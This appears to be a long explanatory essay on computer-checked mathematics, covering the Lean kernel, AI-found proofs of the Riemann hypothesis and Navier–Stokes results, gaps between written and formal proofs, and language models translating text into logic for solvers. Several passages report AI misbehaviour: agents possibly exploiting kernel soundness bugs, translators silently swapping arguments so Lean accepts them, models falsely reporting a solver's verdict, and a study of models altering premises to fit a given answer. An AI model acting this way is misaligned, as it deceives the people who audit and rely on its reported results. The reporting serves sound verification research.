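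The tactics that AlphaProof searched through are instructions for building these expressions. A faulty tactic may build a bad expression, but the kernel then rejects it, so only the kernel needs to be trusted. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (2026) notes that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, because a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

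Lean can also export a proof by writing the finished expressions to a file that other programs can read. Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that Lean's developers strongly recommend running several outside checkers on this file. The export is safer to handle than the source code, which could contain malicious instructions, but it is harder for a person to read because it omits the tactics.

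### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published a guide to claims of this kind on the blog Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The occasion was a release by OpenAI in October of 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Buzzard wanted readers to ask four things before they believed that Lean had confirmed a theorem:

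1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the proof rely on a bug in the kernel?

His example for the first question is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no two positive whole numbers raised to the same power, three or higher, add up to another whole number raised to that power. In Lean one might write

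∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

Lean compiles a formal version of the statement "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then a^n + b^n is not equal to c^n" without error. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, so the statement is false, since a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0.

A true statement that isn't the intended one is more dangerous than a false statement, which can be noticed because nobody can prove it. If someone added to Fermat's theorem the condition that c is smaller than a, then a^n alone would exceed c^n. Every checker would accept a proof of a line or two, even though it wouldn't prove Fermat's theorem.

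The Riemann hypothesis was in a good position here because people had written the formal statement long before there was a proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described adding it to Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. The statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor of the form −2(n + 1) for a natural number n, then the real part of s is ½. Since n starts at 0, the "n + 1" makes the formula start at −2 and avoids the 0 that spoils Buzzard's Fermat example. The statement excludes s = 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to return something everywhere. A number theorist who trusts Mathlib's definition of ζ can check all this in minutes.

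Buzzard's other examples are much harder to judge. The company Axiom has a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its formal statement means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. That is reasonable, since a mistake in the list would probably make the theorem false, but it is strange for an auditor to rely on a proof as evidence that its statement is right. In the OpenAI release, 290 theorems came with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

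The day after Alpöge's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the proof met all four of Buzzard's criteria. For the first criterion, they pointed out that experts in both Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. The communities had therefore already reported a check of the statement when Dasgupta wrote that nobody outside the team had done so.

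Compiling the code mainly required computing power. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and he needed one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. Dozens of people reported that the Riemann proof's code compiled and that they got the same export file.

The third question is whether the code proves the actual Riemann hypothesis. Any of the library's 175,187 files could redefine the zeta function and make the theorem trivial. So the community wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and depends only on Mathlib. Two independent tools found that this statement matches the theorem that Alpöge's code proves. A proof can also rely on an unproved claim added as an axiom. Rubinstein listed the axioms behind the five main theorems and found only the three that Lean's users normally accept.

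### The kernel bug and a checker with its own proof

Buzzard asked his fourth question because Lean turned out in 2026 to have a soundness bug, a fault that can let a kernel accept a proof of something false. Anything follows from a contradiction, so an AI that used one such bug to prove that 0 = 1 could prove the Riemann hypothesis in a few more lines.

For many years people had found very few bugs of this kind. Breitner, who works on Lean, writes that AI models then became very good at finding them, and that there was a short spike of discoveries in 2026 in Lean's kernel, its outside checkers and other proof assistants. Some people began to worry that an AI agent asked to prove a hard theorem might exploit a bug instead. Breitner calls this worry theoretical. He had seen publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky, but he had never seen an agent try this unless someone had explicitly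 asked it to. He is well placed to notice, but he is only one developer and a good exploit would be hard to spot, so better checkers are more reassuring than a lack of sightings.

Breitner first tried a checker that would certify its own work. It assigned each Lean expression e a set, written [e]. Whenever the checker simplified e to e′, it also had to prove in set theory that [e] = [e′]. Whenever it concluded that e had type t, it had to prove that [e] is a member of [t]. This made the checker a certifying algorithm, and a user would have to trust only the small set-theory system. The prototype handled a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra proofs made it too slow, so he abandoned it.

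His next checker, con-leche, was new when Alpöge's proof appeared. It comes with a formal proof that it can never accept a proof of a false statement, so it doesn't have to justify each step as it goes. This also protects against a flaw in the logic itself, which even a large collection of ordinary checkers would miss because they all implement the same logic. The guarantee assumes that set theory is consistent, as most mathematicians do, and someone still has to check the proof about con-leche.

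Alpöge's proof passed con-leche, a second verified checker called con-ron, Lean's official kernel and several independent checkers. Rubinstein ran one of these, nanoda, on the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the five main results depend on, and it found no errors. He ran his checks using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and Claude had also helped to find the proof. The circularity is limited because the verdicts come from the checkers, and Rubinstein published his scripts so that others can repeat the work.

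Mathematicians soon began to build on the result. *Sharp tails for arguments of Dirichlet L-functions* (2026), a paper from the same month, cites the Lean theorems by name in its bibliography and gives the exact version of the file that contains them. Its readers use the Lean proof only as a certificate that the theorems are correct.

### Knowing that it is true and knowing why

James Maynard of Oxford told The New York Times that he was 98 or 99% certain the proof was correct. Dasgupta also quotes him as saying, "We really wanted to know why it was true." Almost no one had doubted the hypothesis, and much published work already assumed it, so mathematicians cared less about confirming it than about the ideas they hoped a proof would bring. Terence Tao of UCLA had made the same point in March, in an interview quoted by the newsletter Understanding AI (2026). He said that people value such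 problems partly because solving them should require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas.

Torres reports that on the day of the release, Tao ranked three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were. A readable proof about the Euler equations of fluid flow came first, followed by a readable but incomplete one about the Navier–Stokes equations. The Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean, came last. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* (2026) also quotes Tao as saying that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" and comparing the work to strip-mining, although he may have been talking about AI mathematics more generally. The ranking is more useful than that remark because it allows for understanding to grow after a proof is released.

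Brian Conrad of Stanford told the Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to publish a proof he did not fully understand. Conrad had spent months reading a rival 940-page draft, written without AI by his former student Alessandro Masullo, which another Stanford mathematician posted online the same day. No checker had confirmed this readable draft, and within hours readers using AI models had reported problems in it. Many checkers had confirmed Alpöge's proof, but for a while no one could read it.

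Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago who blogs as Persiflage, disagreed with Conrad in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), asking whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash. Calegari thinks Conrad's view comes from a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it, and that this is no longer true. He tells his students that understanding is the goal, and he ends his post with "the work on RH can begin". A commenter added that nobody understands the whole classification of finite simple groups either, yet mathematicians accept it. The comparison is limited, because the many specialists who produced that proof understood their own parts.

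Conrad is right that a release like this leaves other people to do the job an author normally does. But Alpöge probably wouldn't have helped anyone by keeping the code to himself while he studied it. Rubinstein had a first draft of a guide online within a day.

Calegari borrows an image from the mathematician Daniel Litt to describe what Alpöge did. In a library that holds every possible book, Alpöge found the one with the proof in it and took it off the shelf. Calegari later agreed with a reader that this makes Alpöge sound too passive, and said he didn't know how to judge the achievement. The image also leaves out how hard it is to find that book, since nearly all the books in such a library are nonsense.

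Claude's suggestion of about √x theta lifts plays the same part here as the midpoint in AlphaGeometry's triangle proof. The Lean code establishes that a chain of this length works, and number theorists may come to see why it has to be roughly that long, but neither the code nor that understanding would explain what led Claude to propose it.

### Tymoczko and proofs that no one can survey

Philosophers argued about a milder case almost fifty years ago. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand cases and had a computer check them. Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that mathematicians expect a proof to be convincing, formalisable and surveyable, where surveyable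 means that a person can check every step from beginning to end. Nobody could survey Appel and Haken's proof. Tymoczko concluded that accepting it let something like an experiment into mathematics, because belief in the theorem rested partly on evidence that a machine had worked properly.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused what a proof is with how people check that they have one. He saw surveying a proof as one way to check it and using a computer as another. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker answered the same year that the experimental element was not new, because anyone who trusts a long hand calculation also trusts, based on experience, that whoever did it was reliable.

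The events of November 2026 support part of each side's argument. Dozens of people compiled the same code on different machines and compared the results, much as scientists repeat an experiment. But the outcome also favours Teller, because this check was far stricter than human referees could have managed on a proof of comparable length. Lean's kernel also checks every proof in the same way, whereas Appel and Haken's computer ran a program written for one problem. The four-colour theorem has since received a formal proof of this kind, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*.

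Neither reply addresses Maynard's complaint. A person who surveys a proof checks it and often learns why the theorem holds, but a machine can check the proof without showing anyone why. Appel and Haken's readers at least knew the plan of the argument, since people had devised it and the computer only worked through the cases. Readers of the Riemann proof had to recover the plan from the code.

### Readable accounts since the release

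They recovered an outline quickly. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, divides the argument into 14 components, but the argument's overall shape is fairly simple. The proof takes a running total over the primes, subtracts its expected size, and combines several such totals. It then shows that there are stretches of x from Y to Y^(3/2), with Y as large as one likes, on which the combination stays below x^(½ + 9ε), where ε can be as small as one likes. If the zeta function had a zero to the right of Riemann's line, the combination would grow too fast for this to happen, so there is no such zero. A zero to the left would have a mirror image on the right, so there is none there either.

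Almost all the difficulty is in proving that upper bound, and the proof uses the chains of theta lifts. Rubinstein's guide, which had grown to 265 pages by 22 November, reduces the bound to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical number theory but proves none of them outright. At that point, a reader could follow why the bound implies the Riemann hypothesis but had to rely on Lean's check for the bound itself.

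On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a much shorter Lean proof of the same five theorems. heise online's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Claude wrote both the code and its explanations. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* (2026) describes two of the longer written accounts that followed.

| Text | Length | Status |
|---|---|---|
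| Alpöge's Lean code | About 17 million lines | Complete and machine-checked |
| Rubinstein's guide, second version | 265 pages | Rests on thirteen unproved hypotheses |
| Sernau's compact Lean code | About 76,000 lines | Complete and machine-checked |
| Sernau's readable Lean code | About 300,000 lines | Complete and machine-checked |
| The rh-lean-roadmap project's account | 1,687 pages | No full human review by the end of November |
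| Naskręcki's written account | 1,155 pages | No full human review by the end of November |

A team in Zagreb led by Siniša Slijepčević has also published a written version of the proof, made with its own AI platform. Slijepčević told srednja.hr (*Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*, 2026) that this version seems to have been the first to cover the whole proof, and that the team had found a much clearer logical structure for it. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London told WIRED Japan that he expects mathematicians working together could produce a readable version of under 10,000 pages, and perhaps under 1,000.

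AI did much of the work on these accounts, which limits how far a reader can rely on them. The kernel checks only the Lean expressions, not the English around them, so an explanation can misdescribe the step it accompanies, as happened on a larger scale with OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof. Until people have worked through one of these texts, nobody can be sure that it explains the proof Lean checked. There are already signs that the method has further uses. On 29 November Axiom announced an extension to another family of zeta functions, in a Lean proof that explicitly assumes three results from the literature.

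The shorter proof makes it easier to understand why the Riemann hypothesis is true. Sernau's compact version omits more than 99% of the original code, so a reader looking for reasons in the original would have spent most of their time on material that the theorem doesn't need. But the shortening also makes it harder to learn how Claude found the proof, because the discarded lines, as with AlphaGeometry's pruned proofs, included whatever detours and odd choices had survived from the search. An auditor who wanted to know how Claude arrived at √x would learn more from the transcripts of its weeks of work with Alpöge than from any version of the proof.

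## OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof: the written argument and the checked one differ

The Riemann proof was released as code, and people had to extract a readable argument from it. Ten weeks earlier, OpenAI had released its Navier–Stokes proof as both a paper for people and Lean code for the checker. Three mathematicians compared the two and found places where the code proves something different from the paper, by a different argument.

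The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether speeds in a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can grow without limit in a finite time. This is one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems, and its official description offers four statements to prove, A to D. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that its AI system had proved C and D. Statement C is that such unlimited growth can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and D is the same claim for a fluid whose motion repeats in space.

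About 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model reached the proof after 88 hours and 2.7 million messages. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to produce and verify the Lean version. OpenAI described the release as "a writeup of the proof and a formalization in Lean". OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* describes the code more carefully, as a formalisation of the "results" in the paper, which only requires the code to prove the same theorem. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* called the code "a formalisation of the argument", which would require it to follow the argument's steps.

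Few people could have settled the matter by reading the paper, which has 166 dense pages. The mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it "is not written for humans". Readers therefore had a strong reason to rely on the Lean check, which gave mathematicians confidence in the result, according to Quanta Magazine.

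### How a wrong proof becomes a right one

*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes how an AI usually turns a written proof into Lean. The AI starts with a theorem already stated in Lean and a written proof of it. It drafts a Lean proof, using the written one as a guide, and revises the draft until Lean accepts it. Lean checks only that the final draft proves the theorem, so the AI can change the reasoning. If the written proof is wrong, the AI has to change it to succeed.

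Their first example is the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Their deliberately faulty proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², with −1 as the double root, and adds that neither factor is negative in this range. The factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 the product is −1 but the original expression is 1. The second step is also wrong, since x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), with 1 as the double root. A square is never negative, and x + 1 is not negative in this range, so the claim is true. When a user asked GPT-6 Astra to write the faulty argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof with the correct roots. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the "translation" could easily conclude that the original proof was right.

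The second example starts with a correct proof that the trace of A² is never negative when A is a symmetric matrix. A symmetric matrix is a square table of numbers that stays the same when flipped across its diagonal, and the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. The written proof changes coordinates so that A has λ₁, …, λₙ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This leaves the trace of A² unchanged, so it equals λ₁² + … + λₙ², a sum of squares.

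Unlike the written proof, GPT-6 Astra's Lean proof doesn't change coordinates. It expands the trace of A² as the sum of all the products aᵢⱼaⱼᵢ. Because A is symmetric, aⱼᵢ = aᵢⱼ, so every product is a square. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), the written proof gives 3² + (−1)² = 10, and the Lean proof gives 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10. Both proofs are correct, but Lean checked only the second and would have accepted it even if the written proof had changed coordinates incorrectly.

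### Four derivatives or five

Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of substitution in OpenAI's release. Lemma 8.6 of OpenAI's paper concerns a smooth function F that repeats in two directions and averages to zero, and the function G whose rate of change along a certain slanted direction is F. The lemma bounds the size of G and its derivatives. In the paper, bounding the first m derivatives of G requires a bound on the first m + 4 derivatives of F, while the closest theorem in the Lean code requires a bound on the first m + 5.

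The difference comes from how each proof adds up waves. F is a sum of waves with different frequencies k. If the first m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, the wave of frequency k has size at most about 1/(1 + |k|)^(m+4). Undoing the derivative can enlarge it by a factor of about 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives can enlarge it by about (1 + |k|)^m. That leaves 1/(1 + |k|)³, which has a finite sum in two dimensions. The Lean code instead uses an auxiliary result that works with fourth powers, so it needs one more bounded derivative of F.

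The Lean theorem is weaker because it assumes more about F. The paper's count works if its earlier bound on the enlargement factor is right, and a specialist could confirm this in a few lines. But Lean has not checked the four-derivative bound.

### A different route to the pressure bound

The second mismatch is more substantial. To show that a certain fluid problem has only one solution, the paper supposes that there are two and proves that their difference, w, is zero. One step limits the effect of pressure near the edge of a ball of radius R. Let B measure the size of w within the ball and A measure how steeply w varies there, and let C be a constant. The paper's bound is

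(C/R) · [(B + 1)·B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4)·B^(3/4)]

and the Lean bound is

C · [(B^(1/2) + 1)·(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4)·B^(3/4)]

The last terms agree once the paper's 1/R is multiplied in, but the first terms differ because only the Lean bound involves A. The paper has an inequality that limits B in terms of A, but recovering its pressure bound from the Lean one would require a limit on A in terms of B. A small ripple can be very steep, so limiting size does not limit steepness.

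The arguments behind the bounds differ too. The paper uses a published theorem about Riesz transforms, the operations that relate the pressure to the velocities. The Lean proof applies these operations to a different part of the formula and controls the result through its gradient, which introduces A into the bound. The Lean proof needs only the simplest case of the published theorem, which follows easily from Fourier analysis. That may be why GPT-6 Astra chose this argument, though there is no explanation in the code. The Lean bound is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment, whereas the paper's holds at almost every moment.

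Bastounis and colleagues show GPT-6 Astra identifying each mismatch in a little over three minutes. In their prompts, they had already named the passage and expressed a suspicion about it, so this is weak evidence that a model would find such mismatches unaided. The researchers describe checking both versions by hand as delicate and very time-consuming.

### What the Lean check does and doesn't support

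Lean has checked a complete proof of the theorem, so these mismatches don't cast doubt on it. Bastounis and colleagues accept that this check shows the theorem is correct. A reader still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the official problem, but that is much less work than reading 166 pages.

Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean code can't be used to show that OpenAI's written proof is right, so the paper needs the same peer review as any other. If the written pressure argument contained a mistake, Lean would still accept the code, because the code does not use that argument. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong.

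It is unclear how much of the paper has this problem. Bastounis and colleagues work through two examples and expect more. They also expect some in a companion paper on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, but they have not examined that paper in detail. The pressure bound is the more important example because its Lean proof uses a new argument, whereas the Lean proof of Lemma 8.6 uses much the same method as the paper, with a less efficient count.

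The release contains a written argument and a Lean argument, and Lean checks the validity of only the second, so an auditor has to assess the written one separately. Neither argument shows how the agents found the proof. The Lean code is an especially poor guide to that because another model wrote it after the agents had finished.

### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

Bastounis and colleagues go further and argue that no AI can translate all mathematical text faithfully. They compare this with the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this in every case.

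Their argument uses an imaginary textbook. Its author picks a polynomial equation and defines n as the smallest natural number for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but if no such n exists, r is undefined and the remark doesn't refer to any number. A faithful translator would have to notice this and refuse to translate.

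Suppose the equation is x + y − n = 0. It has a solution for every n, namely x = n and y = 0, so the n in the definition doesn't exist. Yet Lean can accept a translation of the remark, because its operation for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. The code then has n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean confirms that (1 + 1)² = 1 + 2 + 1.

With other polynomials it can be much harder to tell whether there is a value of n for which the equation has no solution. Even for a single n, showing that there is no solution can be as hard as showing that a program never stops. A translator with a hypothetical device that answered every question of that kind could test n = 0, then 1, then 2, but the search would never end if every value had a solution. Bastounis and colleagues prove that, for equations with at least nine unknowns besides n, no program can always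 decide whether such an n exists, even with the device. They then construct an endless series of harder versions, which is what they mean by calling faithful translation "harder than any computational problem".

The theorem is about a translator that must respond to every possible text with either a faithful translation or a correct refusal. A useful translator could sometimes answer "I don't know", or state the missing assumption and prove only that the equation holds if n exists. People have no general method for deciding these cases either, and they still translate mathematics. Programmers can likewise prove that particular programs halt, despite Turing's result.

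The theorem also doesn't explain what went wrong with the Navier–Stokes paper, because a reader can see the difference between four derivatives and five without solving an undecidable problem. The more likely cause, which Bastounis and colleagues identify themselves, is that the AI has finished its task as soon as Lean accepts its code. The theorem shows that a perfect automatic check is impossible, but it doesn't estimate how often translators fail on ordinary texts.

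### Theorems missing from the code

Actual projects are better evidence about ordinary practice. In spring 2026, Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into a library of 45,000 Lean declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the code. For one book, Meta had reported translating 56% of the target statements, but Jack McCarthy could not find a single one without a fatal error. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, but mainly with other AI models. These forum comments are about individual books, so they don't give an error rate for the whole library, but they show that statements can contain errors as well as proofs.

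Kevin Buzzard, writing on Xena, counts about 38 OpenAI results with a simpler gap, where the Lean code leaves out the paper's main theorem. In one of these papers, OpenAI claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in the Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard has the impression that OpenAI published before some formalisations were finished, and Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the company promised to add more.

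The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports OpenAI's warning that some results without Lean code could contain problems. OpenAI withdrew three papers without such code the day after the release because of a sign error. It also revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. A reader who knows only that a paper "comes with Lean code" can't tell whether the code covers its main theorem. A Lean expert can usually check this much more easily than whether two long proofs agree, because the expert has to compare only the theorem statements in the paper and the code.

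### Comparing a proof with its text, step by step

OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly to Bastounis and colleagues, but the logician Thierry Coquand has responded to the problem they raised. In *Unit* (2026), he agrees that a computer can accept a formal proof that differs from the one in the text, and he presents a proof checker, also called Unit, that helps people compare the two.

The comparison is based on definitions. A checker "opens" a definition when it replaces a name with what the name stands for, much as a reader does at the words "by definition". The writer lists the definitions used in each step of the written proof, and Unit reports any others that it opened. For example, a small written proof that 3 comes after 0 in counting order uses only the definition of "successor", but Unit also opened the definitions of 1, 2 and 3. That is harmless, since any reader knows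 that 1 is the successor of 0. A long list of unexplained openings would be a reason to look more closely, although it might mean only that the formal proof uses two names for the same thing.

Unit can also miss a real change of argument. In Coquand's example, the logician Gottlob Frege proves a related lemma by applying a general rule to one property, but Coquand's formal version applies the rule to a different property for technical reasons. No report of opened definitions could show this change, so Coquand explains it in a comment in the file. Someone also has to classify the steps of the text by hand. Unit checks only proofs written in its own language, so OpenAI's Lean code would first have to be rewritten in that language.

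### Rebuilding the certificate from the explanation

Where a certificate is a simple list of facts, a computer can do more of the comparison. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, from J.P. Morgan, describes a system that explains certificates about financial compliance workflows in English. One network writes the explanation, copying the names of workflow states directly from the certificate. A second network sees only the explanation and tries to rebuild the certificate. A symbolic program then compares the rebuilt certificate with the original and calculates two scores:

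- Soundness is the share of facts in the rebuilt certificate that are also in the original.
- Coverage is the share of facts in the original that are also in the rebuilt certificate.

Suppose a certificate lists five states and each counts as one fact. If the explanation leaves one out and the second network recovers the other four, soundness is 4/4 and coverage is 4/5. If the explanation instead replaces one state with a wrong one, soundness drops to 4/5. An explanation must have perfect soundness to pass, but it can leave facts out.

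On 420 test certificates, 90.0% of the J.P. Morgan system's explanations passed. The best pair of general language models, doing the same two jobs, reached 76.1%. But the comparison favored the J.P. Morgan system, which tried 37 settings for the harder types of certificate and kept the explanation with the highest coverage, while the language models had one attempt each. With a single setting, only 61.7% of its explanations passed. On styles of explanation that were not in its training data, 82.4% passed. In almost half of the failures, the explanation named the right state but gave it the wrong role.

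The check is imperfect, since the second network failed 3.6% of the time even when it worked from reference explanations known to be correct. The opposite error, in which a misleading explanation passes, is more worrying for an auditor. The two networks trained together, so the second may have learned to recover the right facts from wording that would mislead a person. The researchers tested for this and found no sign of it, but say they can't rule it out. The staff who run the workflows found the explanations clear, though there has been no formal study with readers.

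The setting was also narrow, with 207 named states and 48 templates for the reference explanations. A computer can check exactly whether two lists of states match, but not whether two long proofs use the same argument. Bastounis and colleagues consider translating OpenAI's Lean proof back into English and comparing the result with the paper. They think that checking the new English against the Lean code, and its reasoning against the paper's, would be as hard as translating the paper faithfully into Lean.

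## Language models that translate questions into logic for a solver

Lean checks only what is written in Lean, so OpenAI's Lean code could depart from its Navier–Stokes paper. Systems that use logic to answer everyday questions have the same gap between the original text and its formal version. A language model translates a question, contract or company policy into formulas, and a solver, a program that works out what follows from formulas, derives the answer. In AlphaProof the network searched for a proof of a statement it was given, whereas here the network writes the premises and the solver does the searching.

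### What "faithful by construction" covers

*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) proposed this design to fix a weakness of chain-of-thought, the text a language model writes before its answer. The answer need not follow from that text. In one of the paper's examples, Rob takes two hours to shingle a house and Royce takes 40 minutes more than double that. A model reasoning in plain text doubled the 2 without converting it to minutes, then made a mistake in the addition and answered 120 minutes. In the new design, the model writes a short Python program with English comments. The program sets Rob's time to 2 × 60, doubles it and adds 40, and the Python interpreter returns 280. When Lyu and colleagues had the model predict the program's result instead of running it, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell by 50.8 percentage points.

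An early version of the paper calls the framework "faithful-by-construction", a description that applies only to the step from program to answer. The solver produces the answer by running the program, so the program is a faithful account of that step. In a footnote, Lyu and colleagues say they do not claim the same for the step from question to program, which they describe as "still opaque". The guarantee also excludes the program's English comments, because the interpreter skips them and nothing forces a comment to match the code beneath it.

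Two other systems from 2023 helped establish the pattern. *LINC* pairs a language model with a prover for first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not". It made quite different kinds of mistakes from chain-of-thought. *Logic-LM* adds a final stage that turns the solver's answer back into ordinary language, sometimes with a language model, so there can be a second translation to check.

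A solver's derivation is an exact account of what the solver did with its formulas, even when those formulas misstate the question. *Logic-LM* guarantees faithful reasoning "as long as the problem formulation is correct", but that condition is misplaced. Lyu and colleagues put it better when they note that their method reveals the reasoning behind wrong answers as well as right ones.

A readable program can also reveal bad reasoning behind a right answer. Crowd workers examined programs that had produced correct answers, and on one set of general-knowledge questions they judged only 66.7% of the programs fully correct. One program correctly answered that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's conquests, but relied on the premise that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India.

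### A refund refused by valid logic

Suppose a shop's policy reads: "Clearance items cannot be refunded, unless they are faulty, in which case we refund them in full." A customer bought a kettle in the clearance sale, and it leaks. A correct translation needs two rules:

- If an item is a clearance item and is not faulty, no refund is due.
- If an item is a clearance item and is faulty, a refund is due.

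The language model drops the exception and writes a single rule. The solver tests whether "no refund" follows by assuming the opposite and looking for a contradiction.

| Line | Statement | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | For every item x, if Clearance(x), then not Refund(x) | The model, from the policy |
| 2 | Clearance(kettle) | The model, from the customer's message |
| 3 | Refund(kettle) | The solver, as an assumption to test |
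| 4 | Not Refund(kettle) | The solver, from lines 1 and 2 |
| 5 | Lines 3 and 4 conflict, so no refund is due | The solver |

Every step of the derivation is valid and anyone can follow it, which settles two of the four audit questions (validity and readability). It fails on meaning at line 1, and the customer is wrongly refused. A reader with the policy at hand could spot the error in seconds, but the derivation contains no warning of it. The model may have recorded Faulty(kettle) correctly, but because no rule mentions faults, the solver never uses that fact and the derivation leaves it out.

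The five lines only partly explain selection. The solver's part needs no further explanation, since lines 1 and 2 force the result. But the lines don't show why the model wrote the rule as it did, because they would be the same whether it missed the exception, misunderstood "unless", or decided to refuse the refund and then wrote a rule that would do so.

A smaller error would have done less damage. If the model had written only the first of the two correct rules, the solver could not have proved either "refund" or "no refund" for a faulty kettle. It would have returned "uncertain", and someone might have looked into the case.

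### Measured errors in translation

The solver rejects badly formed formulas, so those errors are easy to catch. A wrong "all", "or" or "not" in a well-formed formula is harder to catch. *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026) notes that ordinary parsers and theorem provers cannot detect such errors, so researchers usually check whether the final answer is right. This is a poor substitute because a partly wrong translation can still produce a correct answer, as *LOGICPO* (2025) reports for some either-or sentences.

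According to *NL2LOGIC* (2026), models repeatedly mistranslate words with a hidden negative, such as "unable" or "unaware". Errors also occur when facts seem too obvious to state. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) gives an example: a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and Harry read *Walden*. A solver cannot conclude that Harry gained knowledge unless its input also includes the facts that Harry is a person and *Walden* is a book.

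Contracts often leave assumptions unstated. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) took clauses from real non-disclosure agreements, each paired with a statement that the clause might support or contradict. They relabelled the pairs by strict logic, under which a statement follows only if it cannot be false while the clause is true. This moved 71 pairs from "follows" to "neither". For example, one clause limits the use of information to the purpose it was disclosed for. Most readers would take this to rule out any purpose not stated in the agreement, but that follows only if the agreement states the purpose. Two trained annotators agreed on 81% of the labels, so some apparent mistranslations reflect real doubt about what a text implies.

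Five language models then translated the pairs into logic for Z3, a widely used solver. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced the right verdict 74.5% of the time, and the worst, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 42.1%. Always answering "neither" would have scored 48%. Some failures came from code that did not run properly, which affected 28.7% of Llama's attempts and none of Claude's. Models also added premises with no basis in the contract. Given a clause about returning materials on request, one added rules about permissions and about duties that outlast the agreement. These rates are only a rough guide, because the paper gives conflicting figures for its sample size and stronger models have since appeared.

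Another result from Wang and colleagues may matter more to an auditor. They asked each model to run the solver on the formulas itself and report the verdict. All five models scored higher this way than the real solver did. But in 15.3% to 52.5% of cases, depending on the model, the model reported a definite verdict where the solver returned "neither" when the researchers ran it. The model had reasoned informally and presented the result as the solver's. An auditor therefore needs the solver's own log, because a language model's report that it ran the solver is not evidence that it did.

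### Answering first and writing the formulas afterwards

The third explanation for the kettle, that the model decided first and then wrote the rule to fit, would undermine the design most. Two experiments are relevant to this explanation.

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 logic problems to translate into Lean and prove. In one condition, they told the model which answer to prove and ran every problem twice, once for "true" and once for "false". If the premises are consistent, a faithful translation allows at most one of these proofs, so two successes mean the model changed the premises to suit the answer. Both proofs succeeded on 7 to 11 of the 203 problems from one dataset, depending on the model and the prompt, and on at most four after the researchers removed eight problems with faulty data. The models usually reported failure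 instead of forcing a proof, and the researchers found no systematic cheating.

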